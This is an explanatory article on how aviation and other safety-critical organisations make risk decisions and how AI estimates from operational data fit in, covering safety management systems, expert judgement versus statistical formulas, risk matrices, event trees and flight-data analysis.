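# Human–AI teaming for data-driven risk decisions in safety-critical work

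## How safety-critical organisations decide about risk, and where AI enters

Human–AI teaming is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system share a task and adjust to each other. In aviation, medicine, nuclear power and similar work, the task is often a judgement about risk, such as whether two aircraft will pass too close or whether a patient is about to get worse. People have long made these judgements using experience, written rules and simple scoring tables. AI systems can now estimate the risk from operational data (the radar tracks, flight recordings and vital signs that the work already produces) and give the estimate to the person who decides. Sometimes the system acts by itself and the person supervises.

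Aviation is a good example because the industry has documented in great detail how it decides about risk.

### Hazards, risks, barriers and precursors

*Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) revises the safety-management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight. ICAO's council adopted the amendment in June 2025, and it applies from 26 November 2026. It defines a hazard as a condition or an object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident, and safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of what the hazard might lead to.

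People often confuse a hazard with its consequences. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) illustrates the distinction with a fifteen-knot wind. Such a wind helps an aircraft take off and land when it blows straight down the runway, but it is a hazard when it blows across the runway, because it can make the aircraft unstable and push it off the side. Leaving the runway is one possible consequence of that hazard, as are passenger discomfort and deaths.

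The risk from a crosswind depends on how often aircraft land when the wind is across the runway, how heavy they are, and what lies beside the tarmac. Two airports can therefore have the same hazard and very different risks. Many organisations rate probability and severity separately, then read the risk off a grid called a risk matrix.

A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from reaching its worst consequence. An airline's barriers against the crosswind include a maximum wind speed in its manual, a wind reading from the control tower, the pilots' training, and the option of abandoning the landing and flying another circuit. The psychologist James Reason pictured barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open during the event, when a pilot or controller makes an error. Others have been there for years, because someone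 far from the runway chose the wrong equipment or wrote a procedure that nobody could follow. An AI alert is another slice. It adds protection only if its holes fall in different places from those in the other slices, so an organisation has to find out whether they do.

A precursor is an event or pattern that tends to come before accidents. For example, a gust might carry a landing aircraft well off the centreline before the crew steers it back. Some of the safety barriers have failed, but the last one has prevented an accident. Nobody is hurt and the passengers may not notice, but the flight recorder has stored data on the event.

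### Why counting accidents is not enough

Organisations look for precursors because accidents are too rare to teach them much. Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, in *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, a NASA paper, give the official American figures for scheduled airlines from 2010 to 2021: seven "major" accidents and five "serious" ones, against an average of about 17.6 million flight hours a year. That is one such accident a year for the whole industry. (The figures stop well before the midair collision near Washington in January 2025.)

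Suppose an airline flies a million hours a year. If its accidents occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in a time t is e^(−λt). For an airline with an average accident rate, λt over ten years is about 0.57, so the chance of a decade without accidents is about 57 per cent. For an airline with twice that rate, it is about 32 per cent. Managers can therefore infer rather little from ten accident-free years about which of these airlines they are running, and even less about whether a procedure introduced last year improved or reduced safety.

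Precursors are far more common than accidents. Prinzel and colleagues cite reports of at least 46 near misses in July 2023 alone. This is why ICAO requires airlines to combine two approaches to finding hazards. In the reactive approach, airlines work back from an accident or incident to its causes. In the proactive approach, they collect data on less serious events and everyday operations, and assess whether any of these could lead to something worse. Prinzel and colleagues add a predictive approach, in which algorithms search large datasets for patterns that come before trouble.

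However, a precursor is worth counting only if it is a real step towards an accident. Landings that drift off the centreline, for example, might be common and nearly always harmless. A rise in reports may also mean only that staff have become more willing to write them.

Rare events are a problem for AI as well as for people. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, and several worried that a system trained almost entirely on normal flights would be of little help in an emergency. Large neural networks can memorise single examples, so one interviewee overstated the problem in arguing that machine learning turns everything into general rules and forgets the special cases. But examples of emergencies are still scarce, and another interviewee rightly pointed out that sensors miss much of what happens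 in one.

### The safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal process for finding hazards, reducing risk and checking the result. ICAO requires international airlines, air traffic services, aircraft manufacturers and certified airports, among others, to have one. The 2025 revision extends the requirement to certified heliports and to operators that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally.

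A safety management system has four components. Safety policy covers management's commitments, the money and staff behind them, and who is accountable for what. Safety risk management involves identifying hazards, assessing the risks and choosing controls, which are barriers that an organisation puts in place on purpose. Safety assurance checks whether the controls work and whether anything has changed. Safety promotion is training and communication.

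A real report does not go through these steps in order. Suppose a first officer notices that gusts have been pushing aircraft sideways just before touchdown at one airport, ever since a large hangar went up beside the runway. The American rules on what happens next are in *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

Policy matters before anyone writes a report, because the airline must already have told its employees what to report and which behaviour leads to discipline. It must also run a confidential system in which they can report without fear of reprisal. If the first officer doesn't trust that system, the hazard goes unreported, and later analysis can't make up for the missing report.

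The report enters the safety assurance process, where the rules place the reporting system. A safety analyst compares it with the airline's other information, such as recordings of other landings on that runway. If the gusts turn out to be a new hazard, the case moves to risk management. The airline describes the system involved (the runway, the procedures, the people, the other organisations), analyses the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, someone has to design a control, such as a lower crosswind limit for that runway.

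Before introducing the new limit, the airline must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place. The airline must also have specified which levels of management may accept a risk, so the analyst who found the problem may well lack the authority to make that decision. Because the airline doesn't own the hangar, it must notify anyone it works with who could address the hazard, in this case the airport.

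The organisation usually records the hazard, the assessment and the action in a register, which ICAO describes as a historical source of safety knowledge for later decisions. The case then returns to assurance, where the organisation checks whether aircraft are still drifting and whether crews respect the limit when the schedule is tight. ICAO's manual uses Scott Snook's term "practical drift" for the way everyday work gradually departs from the written procedure as people adapt to real conditions. If the limit isn't working, the case goes back to risk management. Promotion means telling crews about the limit and why it exists, as ICAO requires.

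An AI system could help at several points along this path, although it can't repair a reporting system that nobody trusts. It could group the first officer's report with similar ones worded differently, search thousands of recorded landings for the same sideways movement, or check whether the movement shrinks after the limit changes.

### Decisions in minutes and decisions over weeks

The hangar example contains two kinds of decision. A captain approaching the runway in gusts has to land, go around or divert. That is an operational decision, which someone makes in seconds or minutes, during the work, about the case in front of them. A controller makes one too when turning one aircraft away from another. The airline's choice of a new crosswind limit is a safety-management decision. It takes weeks, draws on many flights and applies to all the flights that follow. Hospitals have the same division,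 between a doctor deciding tonight whether a patient needs intensive care and a committee deciding what score on a warning scale should bring a doctor to the bedside.

The division matters for AI because a wrong estimate causes harm in different ways on each side. The captain has little time to check a recommendation and may have no second source, whereas a safety analyst can leave a doubtful result overnight, look at the raw data and telephone the crew. But the captain's mistake affects one flight and usually shows at once, while a badly chosen limit affects every flight and may seem sound for years because accidents are so rare.

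Responsibility also differs. Hayes and Skogstad note that American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. American safety management rules require an "accountable executive" who controls the money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Control of the money matters because safety measures can add costs. A lower wind limit, for example, means more diversions. ICAO says that an organisation that spends too much on protection can go bankrupt, while one that spends too little can have a catastrophe. A risk estimate can inform this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how to balance protection against cost.

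Operational work also varies. Hayes and Skogstad describe flight operations as centred on certification and compliance, and air traffic management, which one interviewee called "barely controlled chaos", as several people making judgements under time pressure. Their study draws on ten interviews, eight of them with people in Europe, which is too few to establish how large the difference is. Still, the study suggests that a tool that suits the cockpit may not suit the control room.

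Prinzel and colleagues want to narrow the gap between the two timescales. They argue that today's SMS is too slow and labour-intensive to pull together large amounts of data in time to deal with a risk while it is still developing. They propose an "in-time" system that would continuously monitor operations, assess risk and respond with anything from an advisory message to an autonomous action. The paper presents this as a concept for future airspace. If it were built, some judgements that committees now make would appear on a worker's screen during a shift.

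### What AI can do, and for whom

An AI system can contribute to a risk decision by detecting that something is present, estimating how likely or severe a harm is, recommending what to do, or acting. The table gives examples of each for the people who appear most often in this field. Not all of the examples are in service.

| Person | Typical decision | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Land, go around or divert | Detect an unstable approach; estimate the stopping distance; recommend a diversion airport; apply the brakes |
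| Air traffic controller | Which aircraft to turn, climb or slow down | Detect a coming conflict; estimate how close the aircraft will pass; recommend a new heading |
| Operations manager | How many controllers to roster | Estimate when traffic and workload will approach unsafe levels |
| Safety analyst | Which reports and patterns to investigate | Detect weak signals across thousands of flights; estimate a trend |
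| Accountable executive | Whether to accept a risk or pay to reduce it | Estimate the effect of each option |
| Clinician | Whether to treat, test or wait | Detect deterioration; estimate the chance of a complication; recommend a test |

Cockpits already have automated systems that act. Prinzel and colleagues list collision-avoidance systems, terrain warnings and runway-overrun protection among aircraft's existing defences. Engineers wrote the logic of such systems in advance, and regulators approved it. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so it is harder to predict what it will do in a case the data did not contain.

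AI has advanced much further in safety management than in live operations. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels in the summer of 2026. Organisations there were already using AI for safety reporting, incident analysis, operational monitoring, predictive analytics and training. Participants described the industry as "data rich and insight poor", which helps explain the appeal. In 2026 these uses are routine for airlines and agencies with the staff to support them, but probably less so elsewhere. Many of the speakers came from organisations with substantial AI experience, and the report predicts that smaller ones will need a different path. Participants discussed other uses more as opportunities than as settled practice, such as using software to monitor radio exchanges between pilots and controllers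 for unreported precursors to incidents.

In live operations, most uses of machine learning are still on trial or waiting for approval. Hayes and Skogstad found in 2025 that European and American regulators allowed AI only in systems that are not safety-critical, and did not allow systems to keep learning in flight. Onboard software carries a fixed database, and updating it with new data requires further development and another certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects systems that assist or cooperate with people to come first, and mostly autonomous systems no earlier than 2035. In 2026, the Flight Safety Foundation still found no clearly defined route to approval for AI-supported safety tools. It advises running a new tool alongside the existing process and comparing the two before relying on the tool.

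Safety organisations also disagree about the term "teaming", partly for substantive reasons. EASA calls its middle category of systems "Human–AI Teaming". The Flight Safety Foundation warns against treating an AI system as a team member, because users may then credit it with judgement or authority it doesn't have and predict its behaviour wrongly. The forum's participants wanted AI to support decisions in safety management and people to go on making them. That keeps responsibility clear on paper, but it doesn't ensure that the person who signs can tell a good estimate from a bad one. That ability depends partly on how well people judged these risks before they had AI support.

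## Expert judgement, risk matrices and statistical prediction

Experienced people often sense a danger before they can say how they noticed it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how this works among fire company commanders, whom Gary Klein and two colleagues studied in the 1980s. Most commanders thought of only one plan, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, and a plan that suited such fires came to mind. The commander then imagined carrying it out in that building, adjusted it if something looked wrong, and turned to another plan only if no adjustment would fix the problem.

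Intuition of this sort is recognition, much like noticing that a friend looks tired. It can also draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests turned positive, but at first they could not explain how. By taking them through particular cases, researchers identified a range of cues the nurses had used. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

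Daniel Kahneman came to the subject after seeing his own judgement fail. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain after learning this, which is one reason he and Klein advise against judging an expert's accuracy by their confidence.

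### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, improve their odds but still lose many hands they play well. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes broad agreement since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

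People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but didn't wash their hands between patients, so the checks spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

An air traffic controller looking for conflicts (pairs of aircraft that will pass too close) meets both conditions fairly well. Aircraft follow known routes, and physics limits how fast they can turn or climb. The controller watches many pairs in a shift and sees within minutes how each encounter ends. But once the controller turns an aircraft away, nobody learns whether it would have passed safely anyway, so controllers probably learn more from practice about the conflicts they miss than about the turns they didn't need to order.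 Practice also helps less when traffic behaves in unfamiliar ways.

A safety board may have to estimate how likely a midair collision is near its airport in the next ten years. Its members may never have seen one, and most will retire without finding out whether their estimate was any good. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several disciplines on judgements of this kind. Experts on rare accidents lack both a set of similar past events to reason from and feedback on their estimates. They tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Even insurance underwriters, tested on the mortality risks they handled at work, did only slightly better than lay people.

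Some safety targets are too strict to check against operating experience in practice. Designers of large aircraft aim for a system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. As with an airline's accident-free decade, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the hours flown. For a system that fails once in a billion hours, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about three billion hours, so a clean record of that length would be decent evidence that the target is met. All the scheduled airlines in the United States together would take around 170 years to fly that many hours.

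Rae and Alexander think expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight where the expert understands a local chain of cause and effect, such as how a fire spreads or how a loaded structure behaves. An engineer may therefore be able to say whether a given gust will push a given aircraft off a wet runway, but have no special insight into how often the airport will have a disaster. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Neither the experts nor the people who consult them can easily tell where that expertise ends.

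### Formulas against clinicians

Where experts judge poorly, a formula might do better. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of a simple statistical model. The outcomes included success at university, violence and reoffending. The models used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly by neglecting base rates, which are how common each outcome is in the population the person comes from.

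Inconsistency is another cause, and Lewis Goldberg found a neat way to expose it in 1970. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses other people had made independently. Goldberg then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers. In simplified form,

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e,

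where the x's are the patient's scores on the test's eleven scales, the w's are the weights that this clinician seemed to give them, and e is whatever the weights do not explain. On new cases, Goldberg dropped e and used the weights alone. The equations nearly always beat the clinicians they imitated. An equation of this kind contains no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own habits, so the clinicians must have been losing accuracy by applying those habits unevenly from one patient to the next.

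The largest test of Meehl's claim in this tradition is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). This meta-analysis pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which people and a formal procedure had predicted the same thing. The formal procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the procedure was more accurate in 63 studies, the person was more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. So an organisation that replaces a clinician with a formula usually loses no accuracy and often gains some, though the typical gain is modest.

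These findings may not fully carry over to a control room. Most of the 136 studies came from clinical psychology and medicine, and Kahneman and Klein think the tasks generally offered only weak or confusing cues. Formulas do better on such tasks because statistical analysis can detect faint regularities across many cases, which a formula then applies consistently. Formulas also do better on highly predictable tasks, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Between these extremes, where cues are strong and feedback is good, people usually find the cues themselves. A controller judging two converging aircraft is therefore in a better position than the clinicians Meehl wrote about.

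Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for a statistical formula: a trustworthy set of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the investment, and conditions that will not soon change. Bank loans meet these requirements. Few borrowers default, but a bank has so many borrowers that it can still learn what defaulters have in common. An airline could do the same with landings that drift off the centreline, but not with midair collisions, because there are hardly any to learn from. Statistics therefore offers little direct help with rare catastrophes, where the safety board's intuition is also weakest.

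### The broken leg

Meehl recognised an exception for cases where a person knows a decisive fact that a formula lacks. For example, a formula might predict from years of regular habits that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this into mathematical form for a person working with an AI system. Let x mean that a disease is present, h that the person judges it present, and a that the algorithm does; ¬ means "not". What they call Meehl's postulate is that the algorithm is better both at finding the disease and at ruling it out:

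P(x and a) > P(x and h), and P(¬x and ¬a) > P(¬x and ¬h).

The broken-leg condition is that the person sometimes catches the algorithm's mistakes, of both kinds:

P(x and ¬a and h) > 0, and P(¬x and a and ¬h) > 0.

An algorithm can make more accurate judgements than a person overall, while the person still knows something useful in a few cases.

However, those few cases help only if the person can identify them. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a person overrules it in ten cases without special insight. On average, the person will make nine correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct, reducing accuracy from 90 per cent to 82. To avoid lowering accuracy, at least half of the overrides must correct the formula's errors, although those errors make up only a tenth of the cases.

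A broken leg in air traffic control might be a telephone call warning that a flight is about to turn back with a sick passenger. A program that projects the aircraft's path from its filed route has no access to that call. The call is a good reason to overrule the program because the information is specific, can be checked and clearly changes the projected path. A vague sense that the program's output is too cautious today is a much weaker reason, unless the controller has a record of being right in such judgements.

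### How a risk matrix works

For decisions that take weeks, most organisations use a risk matrix rather than pure intuition or a fitted formula. The matrix turns two judgements in words, one of probability and one of severity, into a priority. ICAO's version has five classes of probability, the lowest being "extremely improbable", and five of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

To assess the risk from a hangar that causes gusts which push landing aircraft sideways, a safety analyst first chooses the consequence to rate, here an aircraft leaving the side of the runway. The analyst then picks a severity class, perhaps "hazardous", and a probability class, perhaps "remote". Together, the two classes determine a coloured cell in the risk matrix. In a sample matrix from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reproduced in SKYbrary's *Risk Assessment Matrix* (2023), red means that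 the organisation must design a way to remove the hazard or to lower its likelihood or severity, and green means that it may accept the risk. If the airline lowers its crosswind limit, the analyst rates the hazard again to see whether it has moved to a better cell.

ICAO calls the method simplistic but recommends it as a practical way to see the level of risk quickly and decide whether to act. Its simplicity hides some of the analyst's choices. The analyst could have rated the worst possible outcome, in which the aircraft hits the hangar and everyone dies, or the most likely one, a scare and some damaged runway lights. The worst outcome has a high severity and a low probability, and the most likely one has the reverse, so the same gusts may fall in cells of different colours.

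### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known criticism of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox observed that national and international standards had led to wide use of matrices, but hardly any rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. He also showed mathematically that a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a risk matrix scores probability and consequence from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard low on both scales rates low, one high on both rates high, and one high on only one scale rates medium. Expected loss is probability multiplied by consequence.

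| Hazard | Probability | Consequence | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

Hazard B has more than twice the expected loss of hazard A, but an organisation that follows the colours will deal with A first. A is rated higher because it crosses the line on one scale, even though its consequence is slight. B is below the line on both scales, but not far below on either.

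A risk matrix can even do worse than chance. In both hazards, probability and consequence add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, those rated medium have one number above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their expected loss is always less than 0.125. Those rated low have both numbers between 0.25 and 0.5, so their expected loss is between 0.125 and about 0.141. Apart from ties at the boundary, every "medium" hazard in this group is therefore less serious than every "low" one. Cox found that this can happen when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is generally the case in aviation.

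A finer grid makes a risk matrix's mistakes smaller but doesn't remove them, because lines of equal expected loss are curves and the edges of the cells are straight. Logarithmic scales, on which each class stands for ten times the one below, are a bigger improvement. They turn the lines of equal loss into straight diagonals, since log(p × c) = log p + log c, and the designer can colour the cells along them. This also gives some justification for adding class numbers together, as the FAA's handbook for pilots does, according to *Beyond the Blue Skies* (Halawi, Miller and Holley, 2024). If the steps between classes are uneven, the sum has no clear meaning. Even when every step is tenfold, a single cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, so two hazards of the same colour may still be very different.

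The criticism rests on the assumption that hazards should be ranked by expected loss. A board that dreads one large accident more than many small ones might reasonably rank them differently. But it would have to choose that order deliberately, whereas hazards A and B swapped ranks only because of where someone set the boundary between categories.

### How far raters disagree

Cox's example supposes that everyone knows the probability and the consequence. In practice people have to estimate them, and they differ.

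The most relevant evidence comes from a large European airline. For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events. Agreement was low to moderate. In a related exercise, they used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and concluded that only four could reliably serve as experts. These are small samples from one airline, but the investigators were judging the kind of events they handle at work, which made this a very favourable test.

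Air traffic control has a similar problem with classifying the causes of incidents consistently. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, asked military controllers and human factors specialists to sort incident causes using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a standard scheme for describing human error. Both groups had low agreement on the detailed categories. If two analysts assign different causes to the same event, a later count of causes partly depends on who classified each event.

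Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure and travel. They found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the scatter remained high even after long reflection and learning. They traced it to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which the assessors seldom stated. Vague wording adds to the disagreement. Rae and Alexander note that people attach quite different frequencies to a phrase such as "medium likelihood", so two raters may use the same phrase for different frequencies or different phrases for the same frequency.

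Raters who disagree widely can't all be right, and an organisation that asks only one of them won't notice the disagreement. Even raters who agree might share a mistake.

Averaging several estimates helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Rae and Alexander compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are 250 marbles and two people guess 230 and 280, their errors are 20 and 30, but the average guess is 255 and its error is only 5. If both guess too low, at 230 and 240, the average is out by 15, which is the same as the average of their two errors. So using the average is never worse than picking one person's guess at random, and it can be much better when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Rae and Alexander's review also found no evidence that more elaborate processing of expert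 opinions, with fuzzy logic or neural networks, beats simple ways of combining them.

### The case for keeping the matrix

People who run risk workshops know most of these problems and use matrices anyway. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. But he argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and provokes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. If a pilot rates the likelihood of an event as "remote" and a maintenance engineer rates it as "occasional", each has to explain why, and one may know of something the other has never seen.

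This is a good argument for holding the meeting, but a weaker one for the coloured cell. According to Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, organisations use matrices not only to start conversations but also to rank risks, justify proposals and demonstrate that a control has worked. To demonstrate that a control has worked, the people who chose it often rate the hazard again and put it in a better cell. The new rating records their opinion of the control, but they would need to measure whether aircraft still drift to know if it worked. If the discussion is the valuable part, the minutes should record the disagreement and the reasons for it, because the final colour shows neither.

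### Event trees, bow-ties and the European scheme

An event tree replaces a single judgement of probability with several smaller ones. It starts from an event and branches at each barrier, according to whether the barrier works. Analysts multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of the outcome at its end.

This event tree for the hangar uses invented numbers. The runway takes 40,000 landings a year. In one landing out of 2,000, a gust pushes the aircraft well off the centreline, which makes 20 drifts a year. In one drift out of 100, the crew neither corrects the drift nor abandons the landing, so an aircraft leaves the runway 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. One in 20 of those aircraft hits something solid, which makes 0.01 serious accidents a year, or one every 100 years.

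Each probability in the chain has to be conditional on what came before it. The probability that two things both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), and using P(B) instead of P(B given A) can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the airline took its 1 in 100 failure rate from simulator sessions in steady wind. A gust strong enough to push the aircraft sideways also makes the recovery harder, so in real gusts crews might fail 1 time in 20. The serious accident would then happen every 20 years on average instead of every 100, even though the airline's arithmetic was correct.

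A fault tree runs the other way, from an unwanted event back to its possible causes. If two independent causes with probabilities p and q must both occur, the analyst multiplies them to get pq. If either is enough, the probability is p + q − pq. Halawi and colleagues describe the bow-tie as a fault tree and an event tree joined at the middle. The event in the middle might be "aircraft drifts off the centreline". Its causes, gusts, a wet surface and a late wind report, are on the left, each with the barriers meant to stop it. The possible outcomes are on the right, with the barriers that might still prevent them. Many organisations draw bow-ties without numbers, to see which barriers they depend on and whether one failure could remove several at once.

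Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether splitting up a problem in this way makes forecasts more accurate. The errors in several small estimates may cancel out, and a different specialist can supply each estimate. But the tree may be wrong, or the specialists may misunderstand which branch they are estimating. An engineer who understands runway accidents deeply may know that the tree has the wrong shape, but find this hard to convey when asked only for a number.

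The estimates in a tree also differ in quality. In the hangar's case, flight recordings can supply the number of drifts. Halawi and colleagues point to American models that estimate what happens beyond the edge of the runway from how close the obstacles are and how fast the aircraft is going. The weakest number is probably the 1 in 100, because it concerns what people do under pressure. Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on techniques for estimating the chance of human error in a given task and setting. The field still has little data and relies on expert judgement, according to Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, so a precise-looking figure may have begun as someone's opinion.

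The European Risk Classification Scheme, which the European Union set out in a 2020 regulation, applies the idea of barriers to individual reported events. The assessor first decides what kind of accident the event could most plausibly have become, and how many lives that accident would have put at risk, given the size of the aircraft and what was nearby. To assess probability, the assessor goes through a standard list of barriers and marks which ones failed and which remained, instead of choosing between words such as "remote" and "occasional". Each barrier has a fixed weight, and the total for the remaining barriers indicates how close the event came to becoming the accident. A matrix combines the two results into a score.

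That leaves raters less room to interpret a word in their own way and ought to bring their scores closer together, but the score still depends on judgement. If two aircraft miss each other because one pilot happens to look up, one assessor may count this as a barrier that worked, because pilots are supposed to look out, while another may call it luck. The weights are judgements too, but experts made them once for the whole of Europe, so analysts don't have to make their own for every report. This makes scores easier to compare, but an error in a weight affects everyone's scores in the same direction.

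### What analysis replaces and what it moves

Someone still has to decide which outcomes to count. The hangar's tree counts aircraft that leave the runway, but not those that abandon the landing because of gusts and return low on fuel. A lower crosswind limit would lead more aircraft to abandon their landings, and the tree would reflect the drop in runway excursions but not the added risk from low fuel.

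Someone also has to put a value on harm. Suppose that accidents on the parking area kill one worker a year, while a collision that would kill 200 people happens once in 250 years on average. The expected deaths are 1.0 and 0.8 a year, so ranking by expected loss puts the parking area first. Many boards would rank the collision first, because it could put the airline out of business or because passengers have less say in the risks they run than managers do. More data on either hazard would not settle that disagreement.

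Rae and Alexander cite evidence that experts tend to build a problem around the factors that already have numbers and leave out those that are difficult to quantify. These omissions are hard to notice. At the hangar, a tight schedule may discourage crews from going around, but nothing in the flight recordings is labelled "schedule pressure". Experts also give too much weight to whatever a question describes in most detail. If a tree of possible causes has ten branches for pilot error and one for maintenance, experts will tend to conclude that pilots are the problem.

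Analysis replaces intuition in part of this work. Recorders can count how often aircraft drift, and people should calculate the product of four probabilities rather than guess it. Where there are many similar cases with a measurable outcome, Meehl's evidence favours letting a formula combine the information while a person watches for rare, decisive facts that it omits (Meehl's "broken leg" cases). For rare catastrophes, analysis mostly changes where people use intuition. They still rely on it to structure the event tree, weight the barriers, estimate probabilities for branches with little data, and set the value of a life.

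Replacing "remote" with a number is worthwhile because the estimate can then be checked and corrected. If the airline estimates that crews fail to recover from one drift in 100, it can compare that figure with evidence. With 20 drifts a year on that runway, though, it would expect only about one failure every five years. To learn faster, it has to pool landings from other runways, aircraft and airlines, and work out which are similar enough to include.

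## Turning operational data into risk estimates

An airline may want to know how often crews fail to recover when a gust pushes a landing aircraft sideways. To find out, it has to turn recordings of thousands of landings into cases it can compare. Analysts collect the data, clean them, link records from different sources and label the cases that ended badly. They then fit a model that gives each new case a score, and either set a threshold above which a score raises an alert or give the safety analyst a list of cases ranked by score. Errors in the early steps are the hardest to notice, because the final score looks just as precise when the labels are wrong.

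### What each source records

An airliner's quick access recorder stores hundreds of measurements during a flight, and up to about 2,000 on modern aircraft. These measurements show what the aircraft did, but not why. Radar tracks and the positions that aircraft broadcast cover all the traffic in the airspace, including other airlines' flights, so they are useful for studying close encounters. However, they contain almost nothing about what happened in the cockpit.

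Reports from pilots and controllers often explain why an event happened. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports, each with coded fields (weather, phase of flight, human factors) and a narrative in the reporter's own words. Maintenance records show what a mechanic found broken, which is firmer evidence than a sensor reading but exists only for parts that someone inspected.

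### From recordings to labelled cases

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, describe the steps between operational data and risk estimates in unusual detail. Their dataset covers 71,451 airline flights from December 2021 to June 2026, on two Airbus and two Boeing types. They aim to recognise faults in the bleed air system, which supplies compressed air to the cabin and other systems, before the faults disrupt a flight.

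For each confirmed fault in the maintenance logs, the researchers noted the aircraft, part and date, then retrieved the flight recordings. They discarded flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor readings, and kept 9 to 21 of the thousands of variables that a modern aircraft records. Because some flights lasted one hour and others more than ten, they extracted a short window around each of four moments, such as the change from climb to cruise. Valves move at those moments, so a worn valve is more likely to show up in the data.

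Nobody knew which flights had symptoms, so Lin and colleagues labelled the 100 flights before each fault as "warning" flights. They counted a flight as normal only if it was more than 500 flights before any fault and more than 50 flights after any fault, and they left out flights that fit neither label.

This rule is sensible, but it assumes that a valve is already unhealthy 90 flights before it fails. If the valve was still healthy then, the label is wrong, and a model that correctly calls that flight normal is scored as wrong. Leaving out the doubtful flights also makes the test easier than real use, where an airline has to judge every flight. The researchers split the flights around each fault in time order, using the earliest for training and the latest for testing. That keeps future flights out of the training data, but the model was still trained on the same aircraft approaching the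 same fault, so it would probably do worse on a new aircraft.

### Fixed limits, unusual flights and learned warnings

Exceedance detection, the traditional way to search flight recordings, needs no training data. Safety specialists choose limits, such as a maximum speed at 1,000 feet, and software lists every flight that breaks one. The method is easy to explain and check, but it finds only problems that someone has thought of.

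Anomaly detection looks for flights that differ from most others. *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared it with an airline's exceedance system, using data from the last six nautical miles before 25,519 landings by one type of airliner at one European airport. The exceedance system found severe events in 729 flights, about 3 per cent. It found minor events in 18,888 flights, too many to give analysts much help in deciding which to examine.

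The researchers tried two anomaly detectors. ClusterAD turns each landing into a long list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space and flags points far from any dense cluster. MKAD also compares the order in which switches and autopilot modes change. Both rank flights by how unusual they are, and the analyst decides how far down the ranking to review.

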